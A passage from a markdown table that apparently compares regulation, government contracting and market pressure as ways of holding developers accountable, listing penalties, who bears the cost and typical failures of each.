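| Penalty | A fine or court order, usually after a long process | A lost contract; up to three times the government's loss for a false claim | Lost sales, costlier insurance, a lower share price or a lawsuit |
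| Who bears the cost | The developer first, then its customers through higher prices | The contractor first, then taxpayers if it can raise its price | The developer and its customers; outsiders bear the harm that neither pays to prevent |
| Typical failure | Weak duties and slow enforcement | The buyer waives the rule, or demands fewer safeguards, because it wants the product | Buyers can't judge safety, or have no reason to pay for other people's |
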